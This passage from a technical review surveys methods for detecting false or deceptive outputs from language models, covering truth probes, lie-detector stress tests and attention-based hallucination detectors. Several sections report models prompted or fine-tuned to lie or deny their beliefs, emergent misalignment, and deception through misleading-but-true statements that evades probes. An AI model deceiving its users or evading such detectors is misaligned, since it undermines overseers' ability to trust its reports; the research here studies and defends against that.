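Uniformity is the most debatable of the four. Herrmann and Levinstein include it because a representation that varied unpredictably by subject would be little use to researchers, but they accept that a model could track truth in a more piecemeal way. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a broader disagreement about what beliefs are. Representationalists focus on the internal representations that make up a belief, while dispositionalists define belief by its connection to behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses a behavioural test of whether a single underlying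 belief state could predict a model's different outputs. It finds that attributing beliefs to models can be a useful abstraction, though it tests only one-off decisions.

### Likely wording, obedience and a character's beliefs

Marks and Tegmark's control with likely text had shown that their probes learned more than probability. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, put eight linear probes from earlier research through three harder tests. In each test, the true answer lacks a property that true answers usually have:

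- **Likelihood:** the prompt contains wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, which makes another false answer the more probable continuation.
- **Character's belief:** the model plays someone who privately holds a false belief, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", and who may or may not say so.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

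Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests, and the training data may explain why. Several earlier datasets produced honest and deceptive examples by giving the model different instructions, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, along with examples in which the right answer conflicts with an instruction. This probe passed all three tests, which suggests that the hidden states contain a more specific truth signal and that the older training sets did not isolate it. But the tests cover only a few of the properties on Levinstein and Herrmann's list.

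The main dataset in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* contains 8,916 answers from Llama-3.3-70B and two Gemma models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. Each model answered questions as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters, including a conspiracy theorist who says the Moon landing was filmed in Hollywood. Many of the older probes failed to flag the characters' falsehoods. They had particular trouble when the researchers placed the honest answer and the character's answer after the same character prompt, so that the prompt could not serve as a clue.

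Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief as the answer it gives consistently, over five samples, when it has no incentive to lie. They discarded questions where this answer was wrong. The default belief therefore always matches the truth in their data, so the experiment cannot show whether a successful probe detects truth or belief.

### Common opinion

Claims that were once widely believed offer a partial test of whether a probe detects common opinion. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used statements such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical people from past eras. They scored the statements with probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's data, setting the average false statement at 0 and the average true one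 at 1.

After fine-tuning on in-character answers, the model took on its character's identity 98% of the time. But the probe's score for the period's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, to 0.43, while statements that were accepted then and are still true scored 0.86. The role therefore had little effect on the probe's scores. The character's opinions did have some effect, because role-play favoured false claims that the character would have accepted over false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

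These figures imply that the old beliefs scored about 0.38 before any fine-tuning, well above ordinary false statements. Common opinion could explain this, since many old texts assert these claims. But a claim about the aether may also be harder to recognise as false than "Paris is in Japan". A better test would compare popular and obscure falsehoods that the model rejects equally often when asked.

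Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning on harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. This fine-tuning raised the probe scores of false claims that deny or praise historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged, the misaligned model defended 56% of its test claims. A more thorough form of character training led the model to defend 62% of the character's false beliefs, but raised their probe score by only 0.12. The comparison is rough because the two sets of claims differ. Still, a dispositionalist would probably call both models about equally convinced, even though the probe scores rose more than twice as much in the misaligned model.

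### The text before the statement

A model also has to judge statements whose truth depends on earlier text. *Truth-value judgment in language models* tests how probes handle this by placing a premise before a hypothesis. In one example, the premise is that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and the hypothesis is that its shortest days are in June. The prompt can label the premise correct or incorrect. The researchers also removed premises or replaced them with unrelated ones or random characters.

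A logistic-regression probe for Llama-2-7B, trained on school science questions without premises, gave hypotheses an average score of 0.50 when they had no premise. A supporting premise raised the average to 0.78, and a contradicting one lowered it to 0.24, so the probe responded to context although its training examples had none.

Labelling the supporting premise "incorrect" gave a score of 0.59, which is between the scores expected if only the label mattered and if it had no effect. The score should have been 0.50 or less if the model treated the premise as false because of the label, and should have stayed at 0.78 if the score depended only on how the model represented the premise without the label. Of two versions of OLMo-7B, the one trained to follow instructions depended more on the assertions in the text.

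Irrelevant text moved the score about as far as the real premise did. The shift was about 0.9 times as large with an unrelated premise and slightly larger with random characters. For another probe, which was trained on examples with premises, these ratios fell to 0.58 and 0.52.

A second dataset describes pictures that the model cannot see, so a claim such as "The children are wet" can only be true according to the description. A similar probe gave these claims an average score of 0.67 when the description supported them and 0.31 when it contradicted them. Labelling the description incorrect in the prompt barely changed the scores, to 0.71 and 0.28. Here the probe seems to detect whether a claim fits the description, even when the description is labelled incorrect.

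The researchers also moved the hidden states of premises towards falsehood in Llama-2-13B. This lowered the scores of hypotheses that the premises supported, by up to about 10 percentage points, and raised the scores of hypotheses that the premises contradicted. The model therefore seems to use the direction when it draws conclusions. But the researchers measured the effect only on later hidden states along the same direction, not on the model's written output.

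### The answer the model is about to give

A probe near the end of a prompt may detect the model's next word instead of whether the statement is true. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to label statements True or False under a truthful, a neutral or a deceptive prompt. On simple affirmative statements, the deceptive prompt reduced answer accuracy from 97% to 10% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 98% to 16% for Gemma-2-9B. It had little effect on Mistral-7B, whose accuracy fell from 96% to 92%.

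Linear probes predicted the instructed answer well under all three prompts, with the highest accuracy near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues conclude that the model preserves the facts and reverses its answer in later layers. Their experiment does not establish this, because they trained a separate probe for each prompt. Under the deceptive prompt, the instructed answer is the opposite of the truth, so reversing the sign of a truth probe's weights makes it predict the instructed answer. The results would look the same whether the hidden states encode the truth, the planned answer or both.

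To tell these readings apart, researchers would have to train a probe on truthful prompts and apply it unchanged to deceptive ones. An AUROC near 1 for true statements would suggest that the probe tracks truth, and one near 0 that it tracks the planned answer. Ying and colleagues' dishonest-person test was similar, and its AUROC of about 0.55 supports neither reading.

Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama, the average feature activations under the truthful and neutral prompts were almost the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Under the deceptive prompt, they changed sharply between layers 10 and 16. This does not necessarily mean that the representation of truth flipped. If a feature responded to true statements under one prompt and equally strongly to false ones under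 the other, its average would not change as long as half the statements were true. The measured shift must therefore include something else, such as a representation of the instruction to deceive.

When a probe disagrees with the model's answer, this does not prove that the model has a hidden belief. For example, a model may say that the singer Sting is a police officer while a probe gives the right answer. But in many datasets, probes do better mainly because their probabilities are more realistic when the model is uncertain, not because they find more answers that are both confident and correct. Sometimes the probe does better on one set of questions and the model's answers on another, and combining them improves accuracy. This would be odd if the probe showed what the model really believed and the answers were simply lies.

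### Statements the model knows nothing about

Most probes must classify every statement as true or false, even if the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, add a third category, "neither", for statements where the model has too little support for either the claim or its negation. They point out that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model may never have learned where Bissau is. In that case, the label "false" reflects only what the researchers know.

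It is hard to check what a model has not learned, so one study wrote statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". It included similar statements about medicines and word meanings, and tested 16 open-weight models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

The researchers gave the mass-mean probe, TTPD and another binary probe a way to abstain. They used conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set did not contain exactly one of "true" and "false", they counted the answer as "neither". The binary probes still often confidently labelled the invented statements true or false. They also confidently labelled words such as "the" and "city", before the sentence had made any claim.

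Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method, sAwMIL, trains separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", learns which tokens carry the signal and combines the three scores into probabilities. It was more accurate than the binary probes and transferred better between topics. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so a low score for "true" does not imply a high score for "false".

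They also steered the models just before the last part of a sentence and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than the probability of a random one. The standardised effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL's truth direction, 0.41 for TTPD and 0.16 for the mass-mean direction. The mass-mean direction had done much better in Marks and Tegmark's TRUE-or-FALSE test.

The "neither" probe may partly detect strange names, because every example in its training data contains invented words. Real gaps in a model's knowledge often involve facts stated in familiar words, such as the year a particular bridge opened. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names may not represent these gaps well.

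### What can a user infer from a high score?

A high score shows that a hidden state resembles those of the true statements in the probe's training data. If the probe has also been accurate when tested on similar statements in similar prompts, the score is evidence that the claim is true. That evidence is stronger the more often high-scoring claims in those tests were true.

Even a perfect belief detector would accept false answers that the model believes. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 60 rest on correct beliefs, 20 rest on false beliefs and 20 are guesses, four of them right. A detector that accepts only the answers the model believes would accept 80, and 60 of those (75%) would be correct. A binary probe that also accepts half of the right guesses and half of the wrong ones would accept 90, and 62 of those (69%) would be correct. Rejecting guesses therefore helps, but both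 detectors still accept the 20 answers that rest on false beliefs. The model computes its hidden states only from its weights and the prompt, so if both contain the same error, the hidden states may give no sign of it.

Conclusions about belief need even more evidence. In *Did you lie?*, the paper behind AISI's tests of lie detectors, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) note that a model fine-tuned to say the sky is green might be lying, might believe it, or might just have learned a reflex. They trained 27-billion-parameter models to hold a belief and deny it. One model assumes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but when asked, it says it doesn't know the user's gender.

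The detectors that used hidden states or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on models prompted to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on these trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so chance is 0.5. A detector that read the models' written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney and colleagues call this problem circular, since researchers must be able to detect a belief before they can test a belief detector. They conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

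A high truth score also does not show that a model is being honest. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open-weight models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

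## How do attention-based detectors find errors?

An attention-based detector scores where the model drew its information from while writing a claim, whereas a truth probe scores the claim's hidden state. A model with 1,024 heads produces more than 100 million attention weights for a text of 500 tokens, so every method first reduces them to a much smaller set of numbers.

### Documents and memory

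Attention is most directly useful for detecting contextual hallucinations. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu et al., 2024) gives an example in which LLaMA-2-7B-Chat summarised a news article and included a figure, $100m, that does not appear in the article. A model can copy a figure from an article only if at least one attention head attends to the tokens that hold it. If no head does, the figure must have come from the model's weights or from text it had already written. Low attention to a document is therefore evidence that the document does not support the new text. High attention is weaker evidence of support, because a model can attend to the right sentence and still misrepresent it.

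A model that answers from memory that the capital of Australia is Sydney may attend to the word "Australia" just as strongly as one that answers Canberra, because the fact probably comes from the feed-forward modules. Attention can then reveal the error only through side effects, such as some heads behaving differently when the model is uncertain. Researchers have to find these side effects by experiment, and they may not appear when the model gives a wrong answer confidently.

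### How much attention goes to the document?

Lookback Lens, the method that Chuang and colleagues propose, compares attention to the supplied context with attention to the model's own new text. For each head and each new token, it computes

lookback ratio = A(context) ÷ [A(context) + A(new)]

where A(context) is the average attention weight per context token and A(new) is the average per newly written token. The table shows two cases with 100 context tokens and 20 new ones.

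| Total attention to context | Total attention to new text | A(context) | A(new) | Lookback ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.64 |

In the first case, the context receives most of the attention, but the ratio is low because that attention is spread over five times as many tokens as the answer has. The ratio also depends on the length of the answer. If the answer grew to 100 tokens and 0.6 of the head's attention still went to the context, the ratio would rise from 0.23 to 0.60.

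LLaMA-2-7B-Chat has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every new token has 1,024 ratios, one per head. Lookback Lens averages each head's ratio over a span of text and passes the averages to a logistic-regression classifier, which predicts whether the context supports the span. Suppose there were only two heads, with weights of 4 and −3, and a constant of −1. If their average ratios were 0.64 and 0.23, the score would be 2.56 − 0.69 − 1 = 0.87, which gives a probability of 0.70 that the context supports the span. If the two ratios were swapped, the score would be −2.0 and the probability 0.12.

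The negative weight in this example is realistic, because Chuang and colleagues found that for some heads, looking back less went with more accurate text. They suggest that these heads keep the answer consistent with what the model has already written. Heads with positive weights and heads with negative weights both seem to be useful. When the researchers trained the classifier on answers to questions and tested it on summaries, the 100 heads with the largest weights of either sign gave an AUROC of 0.83, close to the 0.85 for all heads. Using only the 100 most positive heads gave 0.75, and using only the 100 most negative gave 0.74.

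Lookback Lens needs about 1,000 to 2,000 labelled examples. Chuang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the unsupported parts of the model's summaries and answers, and in a check of 70 summaries, 97% of its judgements agreed with those of people. In one version of the test, the classifier scores exactly the spans that GPT-4o marked. Those spans aren't known while a model is still writing, so a second version scores windows of eight tokens and treats a window as hallucinated if any part of it is.

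The detector can also guide generation by choosing between possible continuations. Chuang and colleagues sampled eight continuations of eight tokens each, kept the one with the best score, and repeated this until the text was complete. They could not use the detector to choose between candidates for a single token, because the model computes its attention before it picks the token, so all the candidates share the same attention weights. On 1,000 news articles, the share of summaries that GPT-4o judged correct rose from 49.0% to 58.6%.

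Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *AggTruth*, measure attention to the supplied passage only. Lookback Lens counts the whole prompt as context, including the instructions and the question, so its ratios can change when someone rewords the instructions. AggTruth offers four ways to turn a head's attention to the passage into one number:

- **Sum** is the total attention that the passage receives.
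- **Entropy** is higher when the head spreads its attention widely and lower when it concentrates on a few tokens.
- **CosSim** is the average cosine similarity between the head's attention to the passage and that of the other heads in its layer. The idea is that heads become more alike when the model has no clear focus.
- **JS-Div** is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between the head's attention and the average for its layer.

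Two attention heads can have the same sum but different entropies. If one head gives four passage tokens weights of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives each of them 0.2, both sums are 0.8. To calculate entropy, Matys and colleagues add an entry for all the attention that went elsewhere, here 0.2, so that the numbers add up to one. The entropy is then 1.96 bits for the first head and 2.32 bits for the second.

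AggTruth also corrects for timing and answer length. The model computes its attention before it picks a token, so the weights from that step cannot reflect the chosen token. Matys and colleagues therefore describe each token with the attention weights from the next step. As the answer grows, the passage becomes a smaller part of the text and tends to receive less total attention, so they also give the classifier the passage's share of the text as a feature.

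Like Lookback Lens, AggTruth targets contextual hallucinations, averages its features over eight-token windows and trains a logistic regression on labels from GPT-4o. Matys and colleagues tested it on four models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters. For most combinations of model and dataset, when the passage supported the generated text, it received more attention and the heads in a layer differed more from one another. Both results are consistent with the ideas behind the measures. The best detectors often used only about half of the heads.

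### Attention as a graph

Other methods look at the whole pattern of attention between tokens. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, treat each head's attention as a graph, in which the tokens are points and each attention weight is the strength of a link. They suspected that errors might occur when a bottleneck disturbs the flow of information through this graph. Their method, LapEigvals, describes the graph by its Laplacian matrix,

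L = D − A

where A is the table of attention weights. D is a diagonal matrix that holds, for each token, the average attention it receives from itself and all later tokens. Here is A for a text of three tokens:

| | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From token 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| From token 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Token 1 receives an average of (1 + 0.8 + 0.3)/3 = 0.7, token 2 receives (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4, and token 3 receives 0.1. Subtracting A gives

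L = [[−0.3, 0, 0], [−0.8, 0.2, 0], [−0.3, −0.6, 0]]

LapEigvals uses the eigenvalues of this matrix, which summarise the structure of the graph. A token cannot attend to later tokens, so every entry above the diagonal is zero and the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, −0.3, 0.2 and 0. Each is the average attention a token receives minus the attention it gives itself. Token 2 has the highest value because token 3 gives it a lot of attention. If token 3 instead gave 0.8 to token 1 and 0.1 to token 2, the value for token 2 would fall to −0.05.

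The method keeps the 5 to 100 largest eigenvalues from each head, compresses the full list to 512 numbers and trains a logistic regression on them. Training requires labels, so Binkowski and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge whether each answer was correct. The method is meant to detect wrong answers to questions, most of which the model had to answer from memory. When Llama-3.1-8B answered trivia questions, the eigenvalues differed significantly between right and wrong answers in 91% of the heads. Attention can therefore differ when a model answers incorrectly from memory, although this test does not show why.

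In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) give a simpler account of what these eigenvalues measure. They point out that the average attention a token receives is already a standard measure of attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little meaning, such as the marker at the start of a text. Their detector, SinkProbe, uses the highest of these averages from each head without subtracting the token's attention to itself. It also needs labelled answers.

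The strongest sink was almost always in the prompt, while weaker ones often appeared in the answer, especially in mathematics problems. SinkProbe's classifier seemed to rely most on sinks with large value vectors. This makes sense because a sink whose value vector is close to zero hardly affects the head's output. The 2026 paper presents this as a correlation and leaves tests of causation to future experiments.

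Sinks are also a problem for Lookback Lens. A head that gives most of its attention to the first token of the prompt has a high lookback ratio even if it takes nothing from the document. Binkowski and colleagues therefore argue that attention to sinks in the prompt does not reliably show that the document supports the answer. AggTruth avoids part of this problem because it counts only attention to the document, which does not include the first token.

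*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) presents TOHA, a method for detecting answers and summaries that a supplied document does not support. TOHA uses a graph to measure how far an answer is from its prompt. The distance between two tokens is one minus the attention weight between them. TOHA sets all distances within the prompt to zero, which merges the prompt into a single point, and then finds the shortest set of links that connects every answer token to that point, either directly or through other answer tokens. The score is the total length of these links divided by the number of answer tokens.

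Suppose the answer has two tokens. The first attends to one prompt token with a weight of 0.7, so its distance from the prompt is 0.3. The second attends to the first with a weight of 0.5, and its highest weight on any prompt token is 0.2, so it is 0.5 from the first answer token and 0.8 from the prompt. The shortest set of links connecting both answer tokens to the prompt has a length of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, which gives a score of 0.4. If the first token's highest weight on any prompt token were only 0.2, the length would be 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 and the score 0.65. A higher score means the answer is more likely to be unsupported.

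TOHA's distance depends only on the strongest link to the prompt. If a head spreads 0.6 of its attention evenly over 100 prompt tokens, each receives 0.006 and the distance is 0.994, almost the maximum. AggTruth's sum would count the same attention as 0.6 if those tokens formed the passage. Because TOHA gives a smaller distance when attention is concentrated on a specific place in the prompt, it is better suited to finding errors in copied details than in a summary that condenses a whole paragraph.

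TOHA trains no classifier, but it uses 50 to 100 labelled examples to choose the attention heads that best separate supported from unsupported answers. It then averages the scores of at most 10 of these heads. Many of the chosen heads were copying heads, which match the current text to an earlier occurrence and help the model repeat what came next. Researchers can identify copying heads without hallucination labels, so Bazarova and colleagues also built a label-free version that uses the four strongest.

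When a copying head has nothing to copy, it tends to attend to the first token, and Bazarova and colleagues often saw this in unsupported answers. This does not fully explain TOHA's scores, because the first token is part of the prompt, so strong attention to it should shorten the distance and make the answer look better supported. The score can rise only if the head attends to the first token less strongly than it would to a word it was copying.

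Two related methods use more of the graph. *HalluZig* (2026) tracks how the attention graph changes from one layer to the next. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) trains a neural network, CHARM, directly on the graph rather than using a formula chosen in advance.

### Signs of uncertainty

Some detectors look for attention patterns that accompany uncertainty, so they do not need a source document. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, asked Llama-3.1-8B what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait. The correct answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model's answer included a falcon. One attention head in layer 29 attended strongly to the preceding token until "falcon", where that attention dropped sharply. Most other heads showed no such change. The researchers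 also found similar heads in other models and in summarization and translation tasks.

They suggest that a model without the right fact relies more on what usually comes next in texts on the topic, and less on the words just before. Their method, RAUQ, selects one head in each layer, the one with the highest average attention to the preceding token over the whole answer. It then computes a confidence score *c* for each token:

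c₁ = p₁, and after that cᵢ = αpᵢ + (1 − α)aᵢcᵢ₋₁

- **pᵢ** is the probability that the model gave to token *i*.
- **aᵢ** is the selected head's attention to the preceding token.
- **α** sets the balance between the two parts. It is 0.2 for base models.

Suppose the first token has a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.8. If the head gives 0.7 of its attention to the first token, the second token's confidence is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66. If that attention drops to 0.1, the confidence falls to 0.23, although the token's probability is still 0.8. This lower confidence also reduces the confidence of later tokens, because each token's confidence is calculated from the previous one's. RAUQ averages −log *c* over the answer for each layer in the middle third of the model and reports the highest average as the uncertainty.

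RAUQ covers errors in facts recalled from memory as well as errors in summaries and translations. It needs no labels for the model or task at hand. Vazhentsev and colleagues chose α on a small separate dataset and kept it fixed. For models trained to follow instructions, however, they set α to 0.9 and replaced the token probability with a measure based on the whole probability distribution, so attention contributes much less to the score. The wrong answers that RAUQ missed were mostly common misconceptions, which the model was presumably not uncertain about.

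van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how concentrated a head's attention is. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attention weights and a uniform distribution, which for *T* tokens works out as

divergence = log T − H

where H is the entropy of the weights. With four tokens, weights of 0.25 each give a divergence of 0. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.45, and putting all the attention on one token gives 1.39, using natural logarithms. The maximum grows with the length of the text, but van Dijk found that prompt length on its own did not predict correct answers well.

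The method averages each head's divergence over the answer's tokens and trains a logistic regression that gives many heads a weight of zero. It needs answers labeled as correct or incorrect, and it targets wrong answers to trivia, reasoning and mathematics questions. The tests used three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

It is unclear whether concentrated attention is a sign of a correct or a wrong answer. The paper suggests that a model without reliable knowledge may spread its attention widely because it cannot identify which tokens are relevant, but that a model can also be confidently wrong and concentrate on misleading tokens. In the data, very high divergences were more common in wrong answers, while the average divergence was higher for correct answers in some heads and lower in others. The classifier therefore has to learn from the labels what each head's divergence indicates.

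The signal also seems to be spread over many heads. For Llama-3.2-3B, removing the 50 heads with the largest weights raised the AUROC from 0.858 to 0.872. Using only the attention within the prompt, before the model had written anything, still gave an AUROC of 0.77. The detector may therefore partly measure how hard or ambiguous the question is.

van Dijk also concludes that the signal occurs mainly at names and numbers, because 73% of the words with the most extreme divergences were names. This evidence is weak. Of the 1,445 words in the analysis, 961 were names, which is already 67%, and the most extreme 1% amounts to only about 15 words.

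### Heads that do not line up between models

A classifier with one weight per head works only for the model its training data came from. In van Dijk's tests, no head at a given layer and position was useful in all three models. This is expected because the numbering of heads is arbitrary. Swapping two heads in a layer, along with the matching parts of the matrix that combines their outputs, would not change the model's results.

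Chuang and colleagues found a partial solution for LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, which has 1,600 heads. They ran this model and the 7-billion-parameter version on the same text, then fitted a linear regression that predicts the smaller model's 1,024 lookback ratios from the larger model's 1,600. The classifier trained on the smaller model could then score the larger model's output without new labels. But each new model would need its own regression.

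In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) built a detector meant to work on a new model immediately. To show why this is difficult, they computed lookback ratios for the same hallucinated token in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. The ratios of heads in matching positions had a correlation of only 0.04. For example, the 13th head of layer 30 had a ratio close to the maximum in Llama and close to zero in Mistral.

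The solution is to make the detector ignore the order of the heads. Suppose a classifier gives three heads weights of 2, 0 and −1. If their values are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the score is 1.3. If another model has the same values in the order 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the score is −0.7. Applying one function to every head and then averaging would give both models the same score. LEMON does this with a neural network in place of a simple function. It also ignores the absolute position of each layer, so it can handle models of different depths. This is an approximation, because the order of the layers affects what a model computes.

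Like CHARM, LEMON works on a graph of tokens. Each token starts with its attention to itself and, if the model wrote it, the probability the model assigned to it. The network then updates each token using information from the earlier tokens it attends to and the weights of those links. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so LEMON can score each token as soon as the model has written it.

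LEMON needs labelled text from other models but none from the model it monitors. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, training LEMON on five and testing it on the sixth, with each model taking a turn as the test model. The text consisted of answers, summaries and descriptions based on supplied documents or data. The better of two versions had an average AUROC of 0.69. Replacing its order-independent parts with an ordinary network lowered the average to 0.59, which supports the idea that differences in head order prevent detectors from transferring. A version without token probabilities averaged 0.66, and one with token probabilities but no attention graph averaged 0.65, so the two signals seem about equally useful on their own.

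They then applied the trained detectors to ten sets of answers that other models had given from memory. The average AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.54 for token probabilities alone. Each set had at most 100 examples, and some of the models were very small, with as few as 135 million parameters. LEMON also uses token probabilities, so the result is only weak evidence that errors from memory come with the same attention patterns as contextual hallucinations.

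## Which signal detects errors better?

Neither signal is clearly better. The best hidden-state and attention-based detectors score about the same on new examples of the task they were trained on, and both lose much of their accuracy when the task changes. In studies that propose an attention-based detector, attention usually loses less accuracy. This was not the case in the broadest comparison, where plain token probabilities beat every trained detector on unfamiliar tasks.

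Most of the evidence comes from four studies that ran both kinds of detector on the same text. Chuang and colleagues compared Lookback Lens with hidden-state probes, and Matys and colleagues did the same for AggTruth. *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared ten features drawn from attention, hidden states and output probabilities. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested their own detector, RAUQ, against detectors of both kinds.

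| Study | Errors | Models | Hidden-state detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | Contextual | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Their own, mostly on layers 20 to 32 of 32 |
| Matys and colleagues | Contextual | Four, with about 4 to 9 billion parameters | Their own, on three late layers |
| Wang and colleagues | Both | Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B | Their own, on the last layer |
| Vazhentsev and colleagues | Both | Llama-3.1-8B | Published detectors, including SAPLMA |

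Chuang's and Matys's groups each wanted their own attention-based method to perform better, and neither put much work into the hidden-state probe. Chuang's group used logistic regression with default settings.

### New examples of the same task

Chuang and colleagues trained each detector on either LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's answers to questions about supplied documents or its summaries of news articles. They tested it on new examples of the same task and on the other task. The table gives the AUROC for both versions of the test, one using the spans that GPT-4o marked and the other using eight-token windows. The hidden states come from layer 28.

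| Training → test | Marked spans, hidden state | Marked spans, Lookback Lens | Windows, hidden state | Windows, Lookback Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers → answers | 0.914 | 0.912 | 0.973 | 0.871 |
| Summaries → summaries | 0.833 | 0.888 | 0.952 | 0.853 |
| Answers → summaries | 0.836 | 0.853 | 0.577 | 0.661 |
| Summaries → answers | 0.847 | 0.820 | 0.588 | 0.660 |

On the training task, the hidden-state probe has a large lead over Lookback Lens on windows. This is odd because windows should be harder than marked spans, since one window can contain both supported and unsupported words. Lookback Lens did score lower on windows than on spans, but the hidden-state probe scored higher on windows.

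One possible explanation is that the probe, with its 4,096 inputs, memorised answers instead of learning to detect errors. This could have happened if windows from one answer ended up in both the training and the test half, because neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens and so have nearly identical average hidden states.

The results for AggTruth fit this explanation. For Llama-2, a probe on layer 28 had an AUROC of 0.946 on held-out windows from its training dataset, Natural Questions, but only 0.727 on HotpotQA, another set of questions with supplied passages. AggTruth's AUROC fell much less, from 0.799 to 0.723. The probe therefore lost most of its lead when the dataset changed, even though the task was the same.

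When the test used a new dataset but the same task, the better method varied by task. Hidden states scored about 0.01 to 0.09 higher than AggTruth on question answering in all four models, if we take the best of the three layers. On summarization, AggTruth scored about 0.01 to 0.03 higher in all four.

### When the task changes

Chuang and colleagues trained detectors on one task and tested them on another, in both directions. On marked spans, Lookback Lens and the hidden-state classifier each scored higher in one direction. Lookback Lens scored higher in both directions on windows of text, but its AUROC there, 0.66, is still low.

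The choice of layer does not explain the weak hidden-state scores on windows. Chuang and colleagues also tried layer 20, four layers joined together, and the maximum or average over all 32 layers, but none of these scored above 0.60. The outputs of attention modules, which are also hidden states, reached at most 0.61.

Overfitting is a more likely cause of the hidden-state probe's weaker results. On marked spans, the probe had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on its training data. It has four times as many inputs as Lookback Lens, so it probably needed a stronger penalty on large weights, or fewer inputs. In this comparison, lookback ratios worked better with default settings, but a carefully tuned probe might do as well.

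Matys and colleagues ran similar tests on more models. Each detector was trained on one task and tested on two datasets from the other, which gives four scores per model. The table shows the average AUROC. For hidden states, it uses the best of the three layers on each test.

| Model | Hidden states | AggTruth, selected heads | AggTruth, all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
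| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

AggTruth with selected heads won 13 of the 16 tests, but Matys and colleagues chose the head-selection method by its results on the test sets, which a user could not do. With all heads, AggTruth won 10 of the 16, and its average lead fell from about 0.045 to 0.03. They chose the version of AggTruth for each model the same way, so even the smaller lead may be slightly too high.

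Hidden-state probes were also less stable. A probe on Gemma's last layer, trained on summaries, had an AUROC of 0.32 on HotpotQA, so it usually ranked supported windows below unsupported ones. Truth probes fail in the same way on statements containing the word "not".

AggTruth's results do not extend to every attention-based detector. When Matys and colleagues retrained Lookback Lens on Llama-2's summaries with their own prompt, its AUROC was 0.52 on both sets of questions, compared with 0.71 and 0.63 for hidden states. Chuang and colleagues had found the opposite for the same model and direction of transfer. The prompt may be the reason, because Lookback Lens counts instructions as part of the context.

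### Stronger hidden-state probes

The probes so far average the hidden states in a window, which can hide a single wrong word. An attention-pooled probe learns how much weight each token should get. Despite its name, it does not read the model's own attention weights. It computes a relevance score *r* for each token from that token's hidden state, then converts the scores into weights that sum to one:

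weight of token *i* = e^(rᵢ) ÷ (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + … + e^(rₙ))

Suppose a linear probe gives three tokens error scores of −0.5, 2 and −0.5, and the middle token is the wrong word. The plain average is 0.33. If the relevance scores are 0, 2 and 0, the weights are 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, and the pooled score rises to 1.47 because most of the weight is on the wrong word.

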